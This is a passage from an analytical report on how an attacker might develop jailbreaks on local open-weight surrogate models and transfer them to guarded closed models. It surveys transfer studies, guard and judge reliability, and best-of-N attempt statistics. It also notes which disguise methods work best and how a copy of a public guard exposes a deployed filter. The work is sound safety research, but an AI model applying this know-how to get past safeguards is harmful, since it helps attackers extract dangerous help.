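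The lag may not be shrinking in general. AISI's figures show it narrowing for hacking, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Well-known tests may also overstate the ability of open models. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test.

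The gap may be larger for an attacker working at home, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few people have. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. An attacker with one good gaming computer may therefore be using the equivalent of last year's best chatbot, unless they rent better hardware.

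### Which targets need defending

For an attacker with good local models, a closed model is worth attacking only while it can do something the local ones can't. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Someone who wanted such exploits had much less reason to attack a closed model in September than in April.

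With local models six months behind guarded ones, the models that most need protection from this attacker are those released in the past six months or so, particularly for hacking and long software tasks. If the lag fell to three months, that group would shrink by about half. An older model would still need strong safeguards if it came with unusual tools or private data, and ordinary safeguards against people who have no local model.

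AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Even a perfect defence of the target model keeps a capability from this attacker only until an open-weight model catches up. A shorter lag therefore makes guarding any one model less valuable and leaves less time to repair the systems that model could be used to attack.

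## How well does a prompt developed on a local model work on the target?

By the end of his three weeks, the attacker has a folder of drafts that work on his surrogate. They are worth something only if success at home predicts success on the target. In the notation used earlier, the transfer rate is

Pr[Judge(M(x), P) = true | Judge(S(x), P) = true],

the chance that draft x works on the target M, given that it worked on the surrogate S.

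A surrogate helps the attacker only if drafts that succeed on it succeed more often on the target than drafts that fail on it. A high transfer rate alone does not show this. If the target answers 60% of all his drafts, including those that failed on the surrogate, a transfer rate of 60% means that he would have done as well without testing them there first.

### Why one prompt can work on two models

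Different developers build their models in much the same way. They train on large amounts of text, much of it the same public text, and then teach refusal with similar kinds of examples and ratings. Some also train on a rival's outputs, as Vicuna's developers did. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, models trained on different data for different purposes converge on similar representations, the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input. If this is right, a disguise that makes a request's representation resemble those of harmless requests in the surrogate may do the same in the target.

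Refusal also seems to take a similar form in many models. Researchers compute a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Pushing the model's activity along this direction makes it refuse even harmless requests, and removing the direction makes it answer harmful ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study the kind of nonsense strings that GCG produces. They tuned 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, then tried them on the other requests. Strings transferred best when they pushed the model's activity strongly away from the refusal direction, and when the new request alone had activated that direction only weakly. Similarity in meaning between the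 old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

The attacker can measure such a push on his surrogate, but it may not occur in the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks built directly in a language model's internal representations broke that model but failed on others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that text attacks transfer because text enters every model in a shared, discrete form, whereas each model has its own converter for images. Access to the surrogate's internals therefore helps with transfer only if it helps the attacker find better text.

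A prompt can also fail on the target because it exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate, or because the target's developers have trained the model against that kind of attack. Susceptibility can differ greatly even between successive versions of one company's model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a paper on using transfer for defence, reports that the strings Zou and colleagues tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 but 2.1% of the time on Claude 2.

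### Similar models, similar weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similarity between two models predicts whether jailbreaks transfer between them. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model, about two million in total. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

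If a prompt's ten replies score s₁, …, s₁₀, then

strength = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, …, s₁₀).

A prompt that gets one perfect answer and nine refusals has a success of 1 and a strength of 0.1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. A blind attacker should care about strength on the target because he gets only one reply, while someone with ten submissions can use a weak prompt as long as one of the replies is good.

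To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the nearest representations in that model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. They used harmless prompts so that the measure would not simply reflect how the models refuse.

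The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicts its success on the target, where success means a maximum score of at least 0.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 means that the surrogate predicts no better than chance, and 1 means that it ranks every success above every failure. Unlike a plain transfer rate, the AUROC takes account of the drafts that failed on the surrogate.

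Using each of the 20 models as a surrogate for each of the others gives 380 pairs. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions, which leaves 190 distinct comparisons. None of the highly similar pairs transferred weakly, while dissimilar pairs varied and some transferred well. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was much tighter, and transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity.

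AUROC measures how well the surrogate ranks an attacker's drafts, not how likely each draft is to work, so he could easily read too much into a high value. Suppose he has 10,000 drafts, of which 100 would work on the target, and the AUROC is 0.9. On average, a working draft would still have 990 failing drafts ranked above it. The surrogate has greatly improved his odds, but the draft it ranks first may well fail.

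The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that prompts that give the model a persona transfer far more often than prompts written in a cipher. It suggests that prompts in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models.

### What happens when the surrogate becomes more like the target

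Similar models often share a developer and a training set, so a correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity deliberately. In three pairs of open models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests (distillation). Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair that changed most.

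Transfer to the imitated model improved in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of known jailbreaks and for new prompts tuned on the imitator. The imitator was never trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests, so it can't have copied that model's refusals directly.

This is good causal evidence that making a surrogate more like a target improves transfer, at least for these models. It is weaker evidence that the neighbour measure explains the improvement, because similarity and transfer did not rise in step. The experiment also covered only three pairs, one training set-up and one method of tuning new prompts, and the imitated models were open and had no guards.

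An attacker who trained his local model on a commercial model's outputs would have information about the target before he attacks, although none of the queries he used to collect it would look harmful. If somebody else has already released a model trained on the target's outputs, he can get some of the same benefit without sending any queries while he prepares.

### Results on commercial models

Luo and Han tried 19 kinds of attack on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This table gives the range of success rates within each class, along with the rate for plain requests sent under the same budget:

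| Class of attack | Submissions per goal | GPT-4o | Plain requests, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain requests, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on open models | 15 | 8–16% | 7% | 2–44% | 5% |
| Demands on the style of the answer | 5 | 5–38% | 7% | 0–8% | 5% |
| Fixed personas | 5 | 0% | 7% | 0–1% | 5% |
| Request disguised as another task or form | 36 | 0–98% | 8% | 0–60% | 6% |
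| Prompts written by an attacker model | 80 | 34–87% | 11% | 1–17% | 9% |

The first row, which includes GCG, is the closest to classical transfer. On GPT-4o, tuned prompts scored 1 to 9 points higher than plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the five methods scored between 2% and 5%, no better than plain requests. The fifth reached 44%, but it combined a tuned string with a template, and the figures don't show how much the string contributed.

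The best disguises did far better on both models, at 98% and 60%, although two of the four failed completely on Claude Sonnet 4 and one of those also failed on GPT-4o. Fixed personas lowered the success rate. Persona prompts may transfer well among open models, but Luo and Han tried well-known ones and suggest that newer models have had safety training against them.

Many of these attacks were poorly prepared by present standards. Several of the tuned strings came from Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, both small models from 2023, and two of the four methods in the last row used Vicuna-13B to write or revise prompts. Luo and Han report that attacks on the most advanced proprietary models almost never succeeded in pilot runs, which they attribute to those systems' extensive safety mechanisms. Those runs show that old tricks fail on new systems, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who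 prepares on a good open-weight model from 2026.

A newer surrogate and a newer method can do much better, at least on targets from 2025. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and replayed them on two closed reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer:

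| Method, with Qwen3-8B as surrogate | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Best other method for ordinary models | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Best earlier method for reasoning models | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| The paper's own method | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The surrogate was the same in every row, so it can't explain the spread. The attacker's search method matters at least as much as the surrogate here, and the methods designed for reasoning models clearly worked better on these targets.

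Success rates on the newest Claude models are much lower. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed obfuscation methods produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of Fable 5 (0.04%) in roughly 50,000 attempts on each. The rewriting methods TAP and PAP succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5, and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, so a later release is not always harder to break. These rates are per attempt. The share of goals achieved in at least one attempt would probably be higher.

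Attack prompts can be counterproductive. Maple and colleagues got fewer unsafe replies from three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) with attack prompts than with plain requests.

These rates are not closely comparable across studies. If one paper reports 15% and another 64%, the difference could easily come from the judges they used to score the attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks written in less common languages on three open models. The average success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked for keywords and 2.7% when the judge was a language model with a stricter scoring scheme.

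### A local model that writes the prompts

The local model can write the prompts as well as stand in for the target. When it writes them, how capable it is may matter more than how closely it resembles the target.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how the capabilities of the attacking and target models affect the success of attacks. They removed the refusals from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, and tested them against 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. The attackers used four published methods, three of them single-turn, on 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

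Stronger models were better attackers, and stronger models were also harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues combine the two trends in a capability gap. If the attacking model answers a share a of the exam questions correctly and the target a share t, the gap is

g = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 80% to 90%, which halves the errors, counts for almost as much as going from 62% to 80%. For a typical target, the attack success rate (ASR) then follows

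logit(ASR) = 1.73g − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored 62%. The formula gives it these chances:

| Target's exam score | Gap g | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

By this estimate, a provider's safeguards get weaker when someone releases a better open-weight model, even if the provider changes nothing. The shrinking gap between open and closed models would also help the attacker. If his local model scored 85% and the target 88%, the predicted success rate would be about 23%.

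That last figure is an extrapolation, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The formula uses the best result that any method achieved in up to 25 attempts per request. Most of the methods also let the attacker revise its prompts after seeing the target's replies, so a blind attacker should expect a lower success rate. General capability is also only a rough proxy for how well a model resists attack. The three Llama 2 models and the smaller Llama 3 model were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the fit. They suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which later Llama models apparently did not receive. Among the remaining targets, exam scores alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved.

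The attackers' scores in social sciences such as psychology correlated more strongly with success than their scores in technical subjects. That would make sense if these methods work partly by persuasion, although a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

A test with a newer attacker supports the general idea but also shows its limits. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and several Qwen models as attackers in five-turn conversations. Weak attackers had almost no success against strong targets. Against the small Qwen2.5-7B, however, Opus 4.7 reached 95%, and even Qwen2.5-7B itself reached 78%. On two topics that the stronger target firmly refused, a more capable attacker made no difference. These attackers had several turns to persuade the target, so a single prompt would probably reach this limit sooner.

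The formula also treats an attacker's skill as part of its general ability, but specialised training might raise that skill separately. In *SIRAJ* (2025), which concerns AI agents, a model trained for red-teaming improved faster over repeated rounds against GPT-5 than the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make their measure unreliable, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones.

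### Choosing a surrogate without seeing the target

This attacker cannot directly use the similarity that Angell and colleagues measured, because calculating it requires the target's internal representations. He has to judge how similar the models are from what he can find out, such as who made the target, when, and what they built it from.

Learning that the target descends from an open model could help the attacker most. In *One Leak Away* (2025), prompts prepared with access to an open Llama 2 model succeeded 59% to 76% of the time on versions of it that had been trained further for other tasks. A small company that adapts an open model for its own chatbot may therefore have given attackers an excellent surrogate. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has an equivalent surrogate for those companies' leading closed models.

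If the attacker has no local model known to be related to the target, a stricter surrogate seems better than a lax one. Ball and colleagues found that strings tuned on the better-guarded Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), prompts found on smaller or weaker open models did poorly on the largest one, and the paper recommends larger models as surrogates. *JailMeter* (2026) found that small models sometimes appear safer than large ones because they can't follow a complicated prompt. An attacker who tests on a small model may therefore discard a draft that a more capable target would have followed.

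Strictness alone is not enough, as Luo and Han's figures for Llama 2 show. One of the tuned methods succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama 2 but only 2% against Claude Sonnet 4. Another method succeeded on 2% against Llama 2 and 44% against Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone who used Llama 2 to choose between them would have picked the one that worked less well on Claude Sonnet 4.

A better surrogate would not have solved the problem. Seven of the 19 methods scored above 80% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. On Claude Sonnet 4, the same seven scored 60%, 44%, 24%, 12%, 3%, 0% and 0%. The attacker could use the local results to narrow the 19 methods to seven, but not to choose which of the seven to send. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found in its own tests that some techniques worked across many models and subjects, while the success of others depended on the combination of model and subject.

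The surrogate also lacks the target's system prompt and any guard models, and the provider can change these or the target model itself during the attacker's three weeks of work.

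## What do embedding models and harmfulness classifiers tell the attacker?

Running hundreds of drafts through a surrogate and reading the replies is slow, so the attacker would benefit from a faster way to discard bad drafts. His embedding model and harmfulness classifier can each score a draft before any model answers it. Hossain and colleagues write S for the similarity between a draft and the original request, and H for the estimated probability that the draft is harmful. These are the earlier E(d, P) and C(d), and in this section S no longer stands for the surrogate. The attacker wants a high S, so that the draft still asks for the same thing, and a low H, so that a guard might let it through.

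### What the two numbers measure

S is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, with negative values counted as zero. It reflects their meaning only if the embedding model can handle the language or encoding they are written in. Hossain and colleagues scored some requests that other attacks had translated into Zulu or written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The requests still meant the same, but S averaged 0.14 to 0.20 for Zulu and 0.10 to 0.12 for Base64. An attacker who relied on S would discard these drafts, although a target that handles Zulu would understand the Zulu ones. S can also be high for requests with different purposes, because embeddings depend strongly on topic. For example, a request for a phishing email can score as similar to a request for advice on spotting one.

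For H, Hossain and colleagues use a general language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and ask it whether the draft implies that the prompt is unsafe. An attacker could use a public guard model instead, and his choice of guard would make a big difference. The paper's dataset shows how big. It combines 125 harmful requests with 912 rewriting strategies taken from an existing collection of jailbreaks, which gives 114,000 prompts, and adds about 900 more. These are the shares that three of Meta's guards flagged:

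| Guard | Plain requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, 22 million parameters | 32% | 62% |
| Prompt Guard, 86 million parameters | 2% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 53% |

Rewriting made the requests look more suspicious to Prompt Guard and less suspicious to Llama Guard, probably because Meta built Prompt Guard to recognise the form of an attack and Llama Guard to recognise harmful content. Even the two sizes of Prompt Guard can give very different results. On prompts from one of the paper's own generators, the smaller version flagged 44% and the larger one 90%. A low H is therefore of little use to the attacker unless he knows which guard he has to get past.

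### What both numbers miss

Neither number involves the target, so neither shows whether it will answer or whether its answer will be right.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the "jailbreak tax" as the share of a model's normal accuracy lost after a successful jailbreak. The heavy losses on Claude Opus 4 described earlier are examples. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five scientific benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The larger models lost less than 10% of their accuracy under jailbreaks based on role-play or injected instructions.

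An attacker who uses fluent prose on a strong recent model can therefore expect most answers to be about as good as usual. He can't learn this from S or H, and he can't use them to identify the exceptions.

### How OPTIMUS combines them

Hossain and colleagues combine S and H in a score they call OPTIMUS. Its core is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − H:

2S(1 − H) / (S + (1 − H)).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a draft needs both S and 1 − H to be fairly high. With S = 0.57 and H = 0.43, both numbers are 0.57 and so is the core. A draft with S = 0.9 and H = 0.9 is nearly a copy of the request and looks just as harmful. Its two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, so their ordinary average would be 0.5, but the core is only 0.18.

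The full score multiplies the core by two penalties, each between 0 and 1:

P_S = 1 / (1 + e^(α(S − s))) and P_H = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(H − h))).

P_S lowers the score of drafts that are too similar to the request, halving it at S = s and reducing it further above that. P_H lowers the score of drafts that look too harmless, on the theory that they have lost the harmful intent, halving it at H = h and reducing it further below that. The constants α and β set how sharply the penalties take effect. By default, s is 0.8, h is 0.2, and α and β are both 10. The penalties lower the first example's score from 0.57 to 0.47 and the second's from 0.18 to 0.05.

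### Is the optimum a finding?

The paper reports a "stealth-optimal" point at about S = 0.57 and H = 0.43, the values in the first example. According to the paper, success rates alone don't reveal this point.

Without the penalties, the best possible draft would have S = 1 and H = 0, and a core of 1. The best point lies elsewhere only because of the penalties, and it moves when their settings change:

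| Setting | s | h | α and β | Best S | Best H | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Strict | 0.65 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In the default setting, the formula treats S and 1 − H alike, so the best point has S equal to 1 − H. This is why 0.57 and 0.43 add up to 1. Anyone can calculate this optimum from the chosen penalties before scoring any prompts, so it is not an empirical finding about jailbreaks.

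Hossain and colleagues say that real prompts confirm the optimum because they cluster in the same region. But the prompts' average score was 0.193, below 0.212, the top of the paper's lowest tier, "Safe" or failed. They tested nine pairings of an embedding model with a classifier and selected the one behind this score largely because its average was the highest, which doesn't show that its scores are accurate.

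The penalties also, oddly, give a score of about 0.01 to the draft that an attacker would seem to want most, a faithful copy of the request (S = 1) that looks harmless (H = 0). This can reasonably be defended, because a request whose faithful copy looks harmless probably needed no disguise. The penalties may therefore be sensible for filtering a dataset, where copies and mild requests are a nuisance, but they are much harder to justify in a forecast of which drafts will work.

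### Does a higher score mean a better attack?

A score with an arbitrary peak could still be useful if prompts that scored higher worked more often. Hossain and colleagues compare scores with success rates on 500 prompts in 13 categories, but by their count 498 succeeded, and two failures are too few to show whether the score predicts success. The lowest average score, 0.232, was for requests to plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), though there were only four of these. The highest, 0.334, was for requests about exploit kits. All the prompts in both categories succeeded.

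The paper's explanation is that the score captures stealth, so classifiers should catch backdoor prompts more easily. Its data on the larger set of rewritten prompts are mixed. The larger Prompt Guard flagged 66% of the backdoor prompts and 59% of the exploit-kit prompts, as the explanation predicts, but Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer of the backdoor prompts (52%) than of the exploit-kit prompts (59%).

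There is also a problem with what counts as success. The paper's threat model requires explicit or actionable help, but its headline success rate counts every reply that contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Other evaluators gave very different results. These are the figures for prompts from the paper's generators, which are models trained to write jailbreaks, and for AutoDAN, an earlier automated attack:

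| Measure | Llama 3 generator | Tulu 3 and Vicuna generators | AutoDAN on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Harmful, HarmBench's classifier | 40% | 46% | 43% |
| Unsafe, Llama Guard 3 | 39% | 21% | 95% |
| Harmful, WildGuard (another public guard) | 37% | 27% | 91% |

On the paper's own prompts, the headline success rates fall by at least half when measured with HarmBench's classifier. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the evaluator. HarmBench's classifier scores the Tulu 3 and Vicuna generators slightly above AutoDAN, but the two guard models score AutoDAN far higher.

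Counting refusal phrases can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In a separate test of existing models, HarmBench's classifier marked 73.4% of Vicuna's replies as harmful, while phrase matching counted only 61% as non-refusals. The list of refusal phrases includes ordinary words such as "never", which can easily appear in a helpful answer.

The Tulu 3 and Vicuna generators share a column in the table because the paper reports identical numbers for them, including standard deviations, on every measure in two separate comparisons. Two different models would hardly ever produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. Counting them as a single result is safest.

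The categories are also unreliable. Six language models assigned them by majority vote, and their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.053, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low figure to the number of categories and a conservative calculation. Agreement within single categories was much higher, from 0.37 to 0.80. But two human experts who checked a sample agreed with each other on 97.2% of the prompts about attacks through USB devices, and the models' label never matched theirs.

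Some categories also rest on very few requests. The 912 prompts about privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more rights on a system, are evidently all rewrites of a single request. For four categories, including this one, the example of a "harmful" request asks for defensive advice, which a chatbot should give without any jailbreak. The examples may have been toned down for publication, since Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly all the plain requests about privilege escalation.

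The dataset is still a large collection of ways to disguise a request, but it gives an attacker no good reason to prefer a draft with a high OPTIMUS score.

### Can a judge do better?

S and H describe the prompt, but the attacker can also have an automated judge score his surrogate's reply. That score is closer to what he wants to know, though its usefulness depends partly on how good the judge is.

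Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight common evaluators the same 1,040 replies. The replies came from GCG attacks on two small Llama models, and a human annotator had marked 48 of them as successes. Kappa between the evaluators and the human ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. The best was GPT-4o with written criteria for harm. Four of the others did as follows:

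| Evaluator | Replies marked as successes | Human agreed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 58 | 13 | 35 |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the replies, mostly plain failures. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes, so the evaluators disagreed most on the replies an attacker would care about. The study's first author assigned all the human labels, and another annotator might have counted different replies as successes.

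Two other studies reach almost opposite conclusions about how accurate judges are. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, with a kappa of 0.90. In all five errors, it counted a safe reply as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and three other judges and found that on average they did little better than chance.

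The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 replies, but only for ones that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. That removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. People considered only 1,437 of the replies harmful, about 22%. The paper then measured accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would score 50%. The result describes a judge's accuracy on difficult cases, not on all the replies it might be given.

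However, this attacker collects difficult cases. He tries several hundred drafts and keeps those that his judge scores highly, which include false positives as well as real successes. If few of his drafts work, most of the ones he keeps may be false positives. The same study found this effect in an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt and keeps the reply a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack looked strongest before the results were corrected for the judge's errors and weakest afterward.

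Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On some requests, the study's judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Luo and Han likewise conclude that no judging strategy, including a majority vote, clearly matches human judgments best.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was right. The variation was concentrated in requests about copyright, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. It moved by only 3.5 points for cybercrime, so the wording matters less to an attacker who wants malware. *Know Thy Judge*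 (2025) found that changing a reply's style could also raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed, by as much as 24 points.

The attacker also cannot count on a judge to apply the attacker's definition of success. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they already had.

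People agree with each other better, at least on the overall verdict. In the study by Maple and colleagues, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.63 on whether it gave the user practical help, which is closer to what the attacker needs to know.

Even a perfect match with human labels would not show that an answer is correct. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark code as harmful even if it would not run, and Wan and colleagues' annotator accepted hacking instructions that would not work. An attacker can assess his surrogate's phishing emails by reading them, but he has to test an exploit to find out whether it works, and none of the judges in these studies runs such tests.

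### When the attacker has the guard itself

H usually comes from a stand-in for the target's guard, and one guard's judgments predict another's poorly. *MultiBreak* (2026) judged the same attacks with two recent public guards, and the success rates they reported differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

The exception is a public guard that the provider uses unmodified. The attacker can have an exact copy of it, so any mistake he finds offline is also a mistake in the deployed guard, whereas with a proxy he can only hope that both classifiers make the same mistakes. Maple and colleagues keep the details of their benchmark's judge private for a similar reason, so that developers can't tune their systems to score well on it.

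The copy solves only part of the attacker's problem, because the target also has to give a useful answer. Suppose 60% of the drafts that pass his proxy also pass the real guard, and the target answers 20% of those usefully. His chance with one draft is 20% of 60%, or 12%. An exact copy lets him discard every draft the guard would block, which raises his chance to 20% if the target's behaviour stays the same. The other 80% of drafts fail because the target refuses or answers poorly, and the copy can't help him predict those failures.

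Hossain and colleagues give no example of a company that runs a public guard unchanged. The same downloaded weights can also behave differently depending on how they are set up. Wan and colleagues, for instance, ran Llama Guard 3 without the list of hazard categories in its official instructions. If the provider has made a similar change without the attacker knowing, his copy is again only a proxy for the provider's guard, though probably a very good one.

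## What do more submissions and more computing buy?

If his first submission fails, the attacker can send more, or he can go back to his own computer and look for a better draft. The simplest way to value extra submissions is to suppose that each one succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened to the others. All B submissions then fail with probability (1 − p)^B, so at least one succeeds with probability

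1 − (1 − p)^B.

At p = 2%, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 submissions and an 80% chance in 80. By this calculation, safeguards that stop 98% of attempts give little protection against anyone who can make 80.

The formula usually promises too much, because submissions are rarely independent. The exact version is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_B),

where pᵢ is the chance that submission i succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. A refusal is evidence that the goal is well guarded or the draft is bad, so pᵢ tends to fall as refusals accumulate. An attacker who rewrites his draft after each refusal may learn enough to raise it again.

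### Why the formula promises too much

The same average success rate of 2% per submission can describe different situations. If each of 100 harmful goals has a 2% chance per submission, an attacker who makes 80 submissions per goal achieves about 80 of them. If four goals have a 50% chance and the other 96 have none, the average is still 2%, but the attacker achieves only those four, however often he tries.

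The same thing happens with drafts. Suppose one draft in 25 works half the time and the rest never work. Someone who sends 80 different drafts has an 80% chance of at least one success, while someone who picks one draft and sends it 80 times has a 4% chance.

The error can be large. In Luo and Han's results, plain requests to GPT-4o succeeded on 7% of goals with 5 submissions each and on 11% with 80. If we calculate p from the 7% figure, the simple formula predicts 69% for 80 submissions.

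Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied the effect of repetition directly. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, each goal has its own fixed chance per attempt, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. It follows that after i failures the next attempt has a chance of α / (α + β + i). With their fitted values for GPT-4.1-mini, that gives the first three columns of figures here, while the last column is measured:

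| Attack | First attempt | After 10 failures | After 100 failures | Goals achieved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings from a model trained on Llama 3 8B | 27% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 75% |
| Random changes to letters | 15% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 93% |
| Rewriting by a trained model | 20% | 6.6% | 0.9% | Nearly 100% |

The attack in the first row does best of the three at the start but worst by the end, and random changes to letters overtake it by the 15th attempt. A blind attacker would therefore choose it, while an attacker willing to make many attempts would choose the one in the third row. The first attack is also the closest of the three to this threat model, because its strings come from a generator that learned on a local model. It achieved every goal within 1,000 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of that local model, but failed to achieve a quarter of the goals on GPT-4.1-mini.

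When the number of attempts B is large, the share of goals an attack has not yet achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to B^−α. With ten times as many attempts, the first attack (α = 0.16) still fails on 69% of its remaining goals, and the third (α = 0.99) on 10%. A small α therefore makes risk grow slowly, although the paper remarks that it makes risk grow quickly.

The simple formula can also underestimate the chance of success if an evaluator applies it to each goal separately after a short test. If a goal has a true chance of 0.5% per attempt, 100 attempts will probably produce no successes, so the evaluator will record its chance as zero, yet 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one. Feng and colleagues found that forecasts made this way from 100 attempts missed the success rate at 1,000 by 12 points on average, while their own method missed by 1.7 points.

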